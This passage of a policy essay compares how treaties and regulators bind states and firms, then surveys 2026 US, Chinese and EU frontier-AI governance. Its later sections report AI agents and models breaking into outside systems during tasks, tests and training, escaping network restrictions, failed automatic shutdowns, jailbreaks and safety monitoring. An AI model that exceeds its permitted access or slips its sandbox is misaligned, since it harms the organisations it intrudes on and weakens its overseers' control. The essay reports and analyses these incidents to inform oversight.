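The saccharin case also shows a weakness in the theory. In the worked example, everyone knows the risk is 5%. In reality, a government that grants an exemption may have learned something new or may have given in, and outsiders often can't tell which. A strict rule prevents both kinds of exemption.

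An institution's judgement depends mainly on its staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the NRC had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks", and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more posts. The agency could keep all its rules and still become worse at noticing dangers they don't cover. Entrenching a regulator's legal powers does little to prevent this, because a government can still cut the regulator's staff through the ordinary budget.

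### Forcing review without inviting repeal

Entrenchment can preserve mistakes. Austria's ban on nuclear power may be one, if the country has burned coal and gas instead. Future people may also know more than the present government, and have as much right to govern themselves. Thomas Jefferson proposed in 1789 that every law and constitution should expire after 19 years. James Madison answered that people would stop relying on laws that were about to lapse. In the worked example, a developer that expects the rule to expire before it finishes its project has no reason to spend 2.

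Periodic review needs a default for what happens if the legislature doesn't act. If a rule expires unless it is renewed, its opponents can end it by delaying the vote. A rule that comes up for renewal every five years, with a 90% chance of success each time, has about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of lasting 50 years, even if most people support it throughout. An April 2025 executive order told energy regulators, including the NRC, to write expiry dates into many of their rules.

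The alternative is to keep the rule in force while reviewing it. France reassesses each reactor every ten years and compares it with newer safety standards, and the regulator can demand improvements. The operator can't escape the old requirements by waiting. New York's constitution takes the same approach. Every twenty years, voters decide whether to call a convention to revise it, and if they vote no, it stays unchanged.

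Kydland and Prescott also suggested that new economic policy rules take effect only after two years. A similar delay for safety rules would let a government correct a mistake but not exempt the project currently before it. In the worked example, a developer that skips the precaution and wins a repeal would receive its 10 two years late, which is worth less than 8 today if the developer discounts future money at about 12% a year. The wait would hurt a developer in a race even more, so competition would strengthen the rule.

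Kydland and Prescott allowed an exception for emergencies, and a government that wants a technology urgently will be inclined to declare one. A legislature can also repeal the delay itself unless the delay is entrenched. The arrangement therefore depends on a court or another body that can reject a false claim of emergency.

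## How rival states can bind each other

States can race each other much as firms do, but no higher government can fine a careless state or shut it down. Usually, no court can reject a state's false excuse for breaking an agreement either. The International Court of Justice hears a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its authority, and any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto a penalty against itself. A state therefore tends to keep an agreement only while its leaders think they gain from it.

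### When an agreement holds

Suppose an agreement is worth c a year to a state, compared with having no agreement. By cheating, the state gains a further g a year until the others find out and the agreement collapses. Each year the others have a chance q of finding out, and p is the chance that the agreement will still matter a year later. Complying is then worth c/(1 − p) in total and cheating is worth (c + g)/(1 − p + pq), so complying pays when

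g < pqc/(1 − p)

If the contest has a 95% chance of continuing each year and inspection has a 90% chance of detecting cheating, cheating is worthwhile only if it brings in more than 17 times the yearly value of the agreement. If the chance of detection falls to 5%, a gain of about one year's value is enough. As with companies that police one another, even good inspection does little to deter cheating if the contest will soon be over.

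### A ban on biological weapons without inspectors

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons for attack, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. His advisers thought the weapons were unreliable and added little to a nuclear arsenal, whereas a poor country that copied them could gain a lot. Nixon also faced public pressure. In March 1968 about 6,000 sheep had died near an army test site in Utah, apparently from nerve gas, and Congress had held hearings on chemical and biological weapons.

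The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only the use of biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, also bans developing, producing and stockpiling them, but it has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Grunden and Tuovinen (2025), in *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, note that no biological weapons treaty requires verification and that existing treaties depend largely on trust.

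The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then enlarged its weapons programme. Biopreparat, the network of institutes it set up in 1973–74, was officially a civilian producer of vaccines and medicines. By some estimates the whole weapons programme employed about 60,000 people at its peak. Detection was unlikely, because a tank that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow anthrax, and foreigners could not inspect the tanks. Getting caught also had few consequences. The United States accused the Soviet Union of a violation in 1980, after the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak, but the programme carried on. Western governments learned its true size only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989.

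The treaty therefore restrained one superpower but not the other, probably in part because their domestic institutions differed. The CIA also broke the rules, keeping about 11 grams of shellfish toxin despite Nixon's order to destroy such stocks, but in 1975 a Senate committee questioned the agency's director about it in public. Nobody outside the Soviet programme had the power to question its leaders that way. Manheim and Lewis link incidents after 1975 to weapons programmes in the Soviet Union, South Africa, Rhodesia, Iraq and North Korea, none of which let all its adults vote in free elections at the time.

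However, the United States gave up a weapon that its generals hardly wanted. It kept its nuclear weapons under the same constitution, so democracy alone doesn't make a country disarm. Some Soviet officials also seem to have assumed that the Americans were cheating, and inspections might have reassured them. But the United States, a democracy, blocked an inspection system in 2001 by rejecting the draft after years of negotiations. It argued that the system would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats.

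### Why countries gave up CFCs

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. These gases damage the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 at first required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Panels of experts review the science at least every four years, and a large enough majority of members can tighten the limits for everyone without negotiating a new treaty. By 1992 members had agreed that rich countries would stop producing CFCs by 1996.

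Countries had reasons to join the Montreal Protocol and stay in it. Members could not trade CFCs with outsiders, so a country that refused to join risked losing suppliers and customers. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply, and since 1991 a fund has given them more than $4 billion to change their equipment. DuPont, the largest producer, dropped its opposition to international limits in 1986. It expected stricter American rules, which would have put it at a disadvantage unless foreign rivals faced limits too, and it could sell substitutes for CFCs.

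Countries have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances that the Montreal Protocol controls. An international scientific panel expects the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the treaty will prevent 443 million cases of skin cancer and 2.3 million deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100.

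Some producers cheated. In 2018 American scientists reported that emissions of one gas, CFC-11, had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although countries had reported almost no production. Measurements in South Korea and Japan traced around half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government then cracked down, and emissions soon fell back. The scientists could detect the cheating without permission to visit a factory because the gas drifts across borders.

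The treaty was also unusually easy to keep. In the late 1980s the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it about $1.4 trillion in benefits even if no other country acted, so it had little temptation to cheat. The estimated benefits rose to about $3.6 trillion if others joined, which also gave the United States good reason to persuade them.

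### Counting nuclear weapons

The United States and the Soviet Union had much more to fear from each other's cheating. Their first agreements on long-range weapons, in 1972, relied on satellites to count missile silos and submarines, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. The Soviet Union resisted inspections on its own soil until the late 1980s. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 allowed each side to inspect the other's bases and keep inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles under the treaty by 1991.

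New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors chose a missile at a base, and the host opened it so they could count the warheads, which were covered to hide their design. A country that secretly added 100 warheads would have exceeded the limit by about 6%, but it still could not have destroyed all the other's submarines at sea, so it would have gained little before inspectors noticed.

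| | Biological Weapons Convention | Montreal Protocol | US–Soviet and US–Russian treaties |
|---|---|---|---|
| How others detect cheating | Defectors and spies | Air measurements and trade records | Satellites and inspections |
| What a cheat gains first | A secret weapon | Some illegal sales | A few extra warheads |
| Why members stay | The other members' restraint | Trade, money and a safer ozone layer | The rival's restraint and knowledge of its forces |

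The Soviet Union was still a one-party state when it accepted nuclear inspections, so an agreement between rivals doesn't require both to be democracies. Foreign inspectors partly replaced the domestic ones that the Soviet system lacked, but they counted missiles and did not check whether warhead plants were safe for their workers and neighbours.

Most of these treaties have now ended.

| Treaty | Took effect | How it ended |
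|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972 | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| INF Treaty | 1988 | The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating |
| START I | 1994 | Expired in 2009; New START followed in 2011 |
| Open Skies Treaty | 2002 | The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021 |
| New START | 2011 | Expired on 5 February 2026 |

The US Senate had approved each of these treaties by at least a two-thirds majority, but presidents withdrew from three of them without asking Congress to vote. Leaving a treaty was therefore easier than joining it, which is the opposite of entrenchment.

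New START was weak well before it expired. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19, and President Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that Putin offered to keep the limits for another year if the United States did too. President Trump wanted a new treaty that included China. According to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), Trump's arms-control official Thomas DiNanno said that a treaty with only one other nuclear power no longer made sense.

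China has little reason to accept the old terms. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* puts China's arsenal at over 600 warheads, compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. A limit of 1,550 would not constrain China for now, while a limit of 600 would require deep cuts from the other two.

The Kremlin said in February that Russia and the United States both wanted arms control talks as soon as possible. In late September its spokesman complained that they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) describes a promise of dialogue on nuclear risks that set no timetable and no limits on weapons. Putin said nobody would have to comply with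 the summit's decisions.

### The declarations on AI

Agreements on AI are at an earlier stage. On 9 November 2026, France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The American treasury secretary took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

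ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) lists the signatories' promises. Developers will disclose known risks, let qualified outsiders evaluate their models and maintain ways to shut them down. Governments will give whistleblowers confidential channels and clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including abroad. The signatories will also publish evaluation results that aren't sensitive and warn each other about serious incidents.

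The whistleblower channels could matter more than they seem to, given how the world learned about Biopreparat. But the declaration is voluntary and sets no common limits on risk. A legal scholar quoted in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* said it would not work without regulators to follow it up. A country also loses nothing by staying out, whereas under the Montreal Protocol it would have lost trade. In February 2025, China had signed a different AI declaration in Paris, which the United States and Britain refused to sign (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). Neither declaration has had the support of both leading AI powers.

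On 23 November 2026, at a conference in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a framework within a year for managing AI risks. Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* quotes him as wanting "independent and credible oversight". He suggested starting with common safety standards, risk evaluations and minimum requirements for oversight, according to Digi24's *Șeful ONU cere un mecanism internațional pentru controlul riscurilor inteligenței artificiale*. His term ends this year, so his successor will have to pursue the idea. The United States and China can each veto any framework the Security Council tries to impose.

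### Whether states could verify limits on AI

The usual proposal is to limit computing power, because inspectors can count it. Developers train the most capable models on many thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. The chips sit in large data centres, and the buildings and their power supplies are often visible in satellite images. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, so that inspectors could compare it with the developer's records.

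Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a developer uses 1% of its chips for forbidden training, inspectors who examine 300 at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the misused chips. This works only for chips that inspectors know about, so they would also have to track chip sales and look for hidden data centres.

A limit on computing power also becomes less useful as methods improve. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance halved roughly every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that exceeds the limit today would take only a sixty-fourth as much computing power four years from now, which could be well below the limit. Inspectors also face a problem that biological weapons inspectors would have had, because the same data centre can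 serve ordinary customers or train a dangerous model. To tell the difference, they may need to see trade secrets. Under New START, covers hid the design of warheads while inspectors counted them, but there is no equally simple way to check what a model can do without giving someone access to it.

Some strategists think states could restrain each other without a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which any state that tries to dominate AI alone can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. A researcher at RAND, an American policy institute, replied in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this threat is not credible. Even if it were, rivals would still face the problem of detecting a project before they could sabotage it.

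Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also has mutual sabotage as the equilibrium of its simplest model. The United States and China would both grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Repeating the game makes the rivalry worse in Root's model, although repetition often makes cooperation easier in other games because players can punish cheating later. Decisive new weapons and the possibility of a first strike also worsen the rivalry. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds dangers that both countries share, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it.

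Shared danger could stop rival states from racing, as an invented example illustrates. Suppose racing leaves a state 1 unit better off and its rival 3 units worse off. Both race, and both end up 2 units worse off than if neither had. Now suppose each state that races also adds five percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that would leave each state D units worse off. A state's gain from racing is then 1 − 0.05D, so both hold back once D exceeds 20. This depends on each racer adding risk of its own, unlike in Tan's race model, where a larger D doesn't affect the decision to race.

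Leaders also have to believe in the danger. Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'* reports that in September Trump called the idea that AI might destroy humanity "a HOAX". The ozone negotiators had measurements of a hole over Antarctica and regular reviews that most governments accepted. A UN scientific panel on AI published a preliminary report in July, but forecasts of an AI catastrophe are harder to check than measurements of ozone.

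### How much rivalry limits a government

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) disputes an argument politicians and companies often make, that a country can't keep safety rules while a rival is racing it. Abiri thinks the argument depends on three false assumptions: that a lead lasts, that rules slow development considerably, and that going faster makes the country more secure. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two in thirteen months, so a country that gave up its safety rules for speed might have little advantage left a year later.

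Abiri is more convincing about how briefly leads have lasted than about how much rules hinder innovation. Much of the research on that question concerns environmental rules, which may be a poor guide to AI. Even a lead of a few months could matter if AI speeds up its own development. But the argument from rivalry influences policy whether or not it is right. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and supporters of the ban warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China. Abiri sees a similar pattern in China, though the evidence there is more circumstantial because officials deliberate in private.

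Rivalry between states is a weak excuse for failing to prevent harm that stays inside a country. A government can protect its miners or the people living near its reactors whatever other countries do, and the cost is usually financial. Even during the nuclear arms race, workers at Britain's Windscale plant received on average about a seventh of the external radiation dose received by workers at the Soviet Mayak plant.

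A country's own regulation only partly protects it from a worldwide catastrophe, because another country could cause one. Suppose two countries each run an independent 10% risk of causing one, for a total risk of 19%. If strict regulation cuts one country's risk to 1%, the total falls by less than half, to about 11%. If both countries cut their risk to 1%, the total falls to about 2%.

Caution could backfire if only the winner of a race can cause the catastrophe. Suppose a country with a 10% risk has an even chance of beating a rival with a 20% risk, which makes the overall risk 15%. If the first country cuts its risk to 1% but its chance of winning drops to 20%, the overall risk rises to about 16%. If its chance of winning drops only to 30%, the overall risk falls to about 14%. Unilateral caution is most likely to backfire when it slows a country down a lot and the rival is much more reckless.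 If both countries had started with a 10% risk, the first country's caution would have reduced the overall risk however much speed it lost, as long as it kept some chance of winning and the rival didn't become more reckless.

Domestic institutions also affect whether rivals can reach an agreement. The prospect of American rules on CFCs gave DuPont a reason to want international ones. A country whose regulators already inspect its AI developers could share the regulators' findings with a rival, and protected whistleblowers would make a project harder to hide. A rival that publishes nothing would have to accept foreign inspectors instead, as the Soviet Union did for its missiles.

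## How frontier AI is governed in the United States and China

Neither the United States nor China requires developers to have a licence to train frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In both countries, competing companies build these models, and the government promotes the technology but also worries about its risks. The two governments differ mainly in what officials check before the public can use a model.

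| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Investors and customers, including the military | Companies and investors, with help from state funds |
| Who sets the pace? | Mostly the companies | Mostly the companies, within national plans and with fewer chips |
| Who inspects? | Company staff, hired testers and, by agreement, government agencies | Company staff, and officials who register public services |
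| Who can stop a training run? | The company | The company, and in practice probably the government |
| Who can stop a release? | The company, and the government through export controls | The company and the internet regulator |

### Voluntary inspection in the United States

The American government is a customer of the AI companies it inspects. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the Department of War agreed in May to put eight AI companies' systems on its classified networks. Because the government wants the newest models for its armed forces, it has a reason not to delay them.

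In June 2026 President Trump signed an order inviting developers to give federal agencies access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had set 90 days, but companies and David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, lobbied against it, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. A classified test determines which models qualify, and the order rules out any licensing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. In September advocacy organisations complained in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that the government had kept the details of the review confidential. Outsiders therefore can't judge how strict the review is.

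Six companies went a little further on 29 September, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor then does the same. An independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings and makes sure the problems get fixed.

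The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed to form the teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to hold the board committee's first review by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Each company hires its own auditor, and there is no common test, so a model that failed one audit might have passed another. An auditor who finds a model unsafe can tell the board but can't stop the release.

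Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the US government's AI task force. He rejects a pause and compares AI with early air travel: "We promoted both aviation and safety at the same time." Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* quotes him as saying the government will do the same with AI. But in 1996, after an airliner crash in Florida killed 110 people, Congress removed the promotion of air travel from the aviation safety regulator's duties, much as it had split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974.

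States have passed the only American laws aimed specifically at frontier developers. California's SB 53, a milder successor to a bill the governor vetoed in 2024, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a plan for reducing catastrophic risks, and must report certain incidents to the state. They may not punish whistleblowers. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. New York passed a similar law. The federal government may try to overturn such laws. Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026) describes an order from December 2025 that set up a team to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold about $21 billion in broadband funds from states with "onerous" ones.

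### The order that took two models offline

Export law also gives the US government a much stronger power. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreigners, including the company's own foreign employees, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. In response, Anthropic switched both off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific reason. The company believed officials had learned of what it considered a minor jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Government testers had helped probe those safeguards for weeks before the launch.

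The government lifted the order on 30 June. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to work with officials on releasing future models. OpenAI had meanwhile limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported extensive testing but objected to "the government picking the customers".

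American officials can therefore stop a release within hours, even though no law sets out when an AI model is too dangerous to sell. Anthropic says it wants the government to have the power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process with clear rules. The company could be expected to dispute an order against its own product, but by the time of the June order, the Department of Defense had already labelled it a security risk to its suppliers, and Anthropic was suing over the label. Nothing shows that the order was retaliation, but nobody can rule it out because officials don't have to publish their reasons. An independent regulator would protect developers from a hostile government, in addition to protecting the public from carelessly developed models.

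The order also had a narrow purpose. Export law controls who may have a technology, so it gives officials no obvious way to stop a company from training a dangerous model in the United States with American staff.

### Registration and export controls in China

China's developers also compete for customers. Alibaba, which sells cloud computing, promised in 2025 to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and computing over three years. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. The state also invests, for example through a 60 billion yuan national AI fund, and its "AI Plus" plan aims for AI agents and devices to reach 70% of key sectors by 2027. The plan sets a target for using AI, but companies still decide which models to train, which makes the system very different from Soviet planning.

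A shortage of advanced chips slows Chinese developers more than any safety rule does. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the largest Chinese models took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, a fifth of the threshold in California's law.

Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator if their service could influence public opinion. Since September 2025, they have also had to label AI-generated content. Unlike the United States, China therefore requires a check before release. But most of the 31 risks listed in a technical standard for the assessment concern illegal or politically unwelcome content, discrimination and privacy. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must give acceptable answers to at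 least 90% of a random sample of at least 1,000 of them. A model that is good at breaking into computers could still pass. The registration rules also exempt models that a company uses only for its own research. For more extreme dangers, China has relied largely on promises, such as the safety commitments that 17 companies signed in December 2024.

On 16 October 2026 China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. A company would need a licence to export the core technology of a model that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), or ranks in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or usage. The proposal would ban exports of core technology from models trained on sensitive national data, according to Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*.

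China's commerce ministry said the draft AI export controls would prevent misuse and keep AI "under human control", according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The controls could make it harder for foreign criminals to obtain a powerful model, but a Chinese company could still build a dangerous one and use it in China. The draft may also encourage haste because it exempts technology that is already public. As ChinaTalk notes, this gives developers a reason to publish their largest models before the rule becomes final.

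Chinese officials probably have more power to stop a project than American ones do. In 2020 regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's record share sale two days before trading was due to begin. More recently they forced Meta to reverse its purchase of Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that had moved to Singapore. In both cases the government knew about the deal because the companies had announced it, but officials get no such notice of a fault in a private training run.

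### What the European Union requires

The European Union has the most demanding law of the three. Since August 2025, companies that sell general-purpose models there have had to document them and publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses a "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, its developer must also test it, reduce the worst risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and restrict a model's sale. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027, and its rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, to August 2028.

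American companies have to comply with European rules if they want European customers. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a single set of procedures meant to meet both the European and Californian rules. The framework applies to models the company has released, but only in some cases to those it uses internally. Several of the year's incidents involved models that were still being trained or tested.

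### Models that entered real systems

AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools such as web browsers, broke into other organisations' computers several times in 2026.

| Incident | Who noticed | When others learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent enters an Australian government portal, June | OpenAI, in August | The government on 10 September |
| OpenAI models attack the AI platform Hugging Face, July | OpenAI and independent researchers, after about a week | The public on 21 July |
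| Claude models enter three organisations' systems during tests | Anthropic, while searching old records | The public on 30 July |
| Meta model enters an outside service during a test | Meta's testing contractor | The public on 5 August |
| Claude Mythos 5 takes unauthorised actions online during a British test | British government testers | They reported it on 4 August |
| OpenAI model reaches the internet during training, 20 September | OpenAI | The public within a week |

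The Anthropic and Meta incidents both involved Irregular, an Israeli contractor that tests how well models can hack. *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) reports that Irregular was also involved in another OpenAI incident, in which a fictional target had the same name as a real website. Anthropic had told its models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular had left them connected. Meta learned of its case only when Irregular told it, according to *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* (Griffin and Metz).

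Three rivals made much the same mistake because they had hired the same tester. When a whole industry relies on one inspector, outside inspection protects less than it seems to, because an error in the inspector's methods affects every company. The Accord's auditors could have the same problem if most of the six companies hire the same few firms.

But the companies also learned from each other. Nine days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic published its own findings and urged other laboratories to check their records. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic's search of 141,000 records missed a fourth incident, and that it then searched 481 million and found no more. The companies are racing each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union were during the Cold War, but they can read about each other's accidents. Hanford could not learn from the waste tank explosion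 at Mayak because the Soviet government kept it secret.

Anthropic then invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate, gave it wide access to records, and let employees share confidential information with it. This is better access than many regulators have had, but the agreement initially ran for only eight weeks and could be extended only if both sides agreed.

### The 84-day delay in Australia

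The Australian case shows most clearly what happens when a company can choose whether to report. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from nearly 100 pages of emails and messages that a senator had asked the government to release. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public files. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had read patients' records.

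OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August but did not email the responsible agency until 10 September, and then used an address meant for tips from the public. Staff there saw the email a day and a half later, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Australia's deputy prime minister had met Altman about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, with six cases that did not include this breach. Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* explains that cases affecting other organisations follow a slower track for security reasons.

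About 54 of the 84 days passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, and the other 30 or so passed before it told anyone in Australia. A law that only set a deadline for reporting known incidents would have shortened the second period but not the first. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's systems hadn't detected the intrusion either.

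Nobody could compel OpenAI to report the breach sooner. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, the breach broke no existing Australian law, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told the country's parliament that notification was at their discretion. California's reporting rule mainly covers incidents that cause death or injury or reveal a greater risk of catastrophe, so it probably didn't apply. OpenAI has since signed the Paris Call, a voluntary pledge to warn about serious incidents.

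Australia now plans a law requiring companies to report such incidents, and a regulator that can test models and impose large penalties. Companies that report quickly would get some protection. That is sensible, because punishing every incident gives companies a reason to hide them, as China's limits on workplace deaths did. Suppose reporting costs a company R in embarrassment and repairs, and hiding an incident brings a fine F if someone else discovers it, which happens with probability q. The company gains by reporting only if

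R < qF

If R is $1 million and q is 5%, the fine has to exceed $20 million. Protecting companies that report lowers R, while better monitoring by possible victims raises q.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI twice stopped training for safety reasons in 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the first pause to the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

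The new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored, and OpenAI said it would not charge customers for it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic didn't pause, saying its safeguards already prevented the behaviour that had made OpenAI pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

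OpenAI accepted a delay and a large cost while its closest rival carried on, which is evidence against the strongest version of the economic explanation. But the company had just suffered a public embarrassment, it could keep selling its existing models, and the pause lasted only two weeks, which is a much easier test than a year would be.

The second pause followed a failure of the new safeguards. On 20 September a model that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. The automatic shutdown didn't work, and staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. The August procedure required staff to pause a run if they could not rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

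OpenAI then paused all training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until 1 October. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that OpenAI abandoned the training of the model involved. The company had written a safety case, a reasoned argument that the work was safe enough, which assumed that the model couldn't reach the internet. OpenAI itself discovered that this assumption was wrong, chose how long to stop and decided when it was safe to continue. It handled these steps responsibly, but an outside inspector might have questioned the assumption before the run began.

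The News International's *China proposes tighter AI export controls amid US rivalry* carries a headline reporting that the US Federal Trade Commission has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over safety incidents. The commission can demand documents and sue over deceptive claims, but it doesn't license training runs.

### Grading companies' safety practices

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, grades developers in its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, a panel of experts graded them on 35 indicators, including safety tests, published policies and whistleblower protections.

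| Grade | American companies | Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| C+ | Anthropic, OpenAI | |
| C | Google DeepMind | |
| D | xAI, Meta | Z.ai, DeepSeek |
| D− | | Alibaba Cloud |

The top three companies are all American, but Meta and xAI did about as well as two of the Chinese companies. National laws can't explain why Anthropic scored so much higher than Meta, since both are subject to the same ones. The unusual ownership of Anthropic and OpenAI might have helped their scores, or their founders may have chosen it because they already cared about safety. But Google DeepMind, which belongs to an ordinary company, did nearly as well as OpenAI. No company scored above D for its plans to control AI more capable than people.

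The index relies heavily on what companies publish or tell its researchers. Chinese companies submit unpublished safety assessments to officials and have had less reason to publish their own policies. The institute noted that binding Chinese rules, such as those on labelling and incident reporting, give companies there a stronger baseline in some areas. A low grade may therefore reflect either weak safety practices or practices that outsiders can't see.

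A high grade can also mislead. OpenAI shared the top grade, and six months later its agent entered the Medicare portal unnoticed. Counting published incidents would be no better a way to judge safety. Suppose two companies each have 20 incidents in a year. One finds and publishes 15 of them, and the other finds 4 and publishes 1. The first looks fifteen times as dangerous, but it is better placed to prevent the next incident because it finds more of them.

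Testing the models directly avoids some of these problems. In September 2025 the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. But the centre is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American AI, and its tests measured resistance to misuse, not how carefully DeepSeek controls its models during training. British testers have less of a stake in the rivalry between American and Chinese companies, but the accidents they found involved American models. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* mentions 19 attempted attacks by Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

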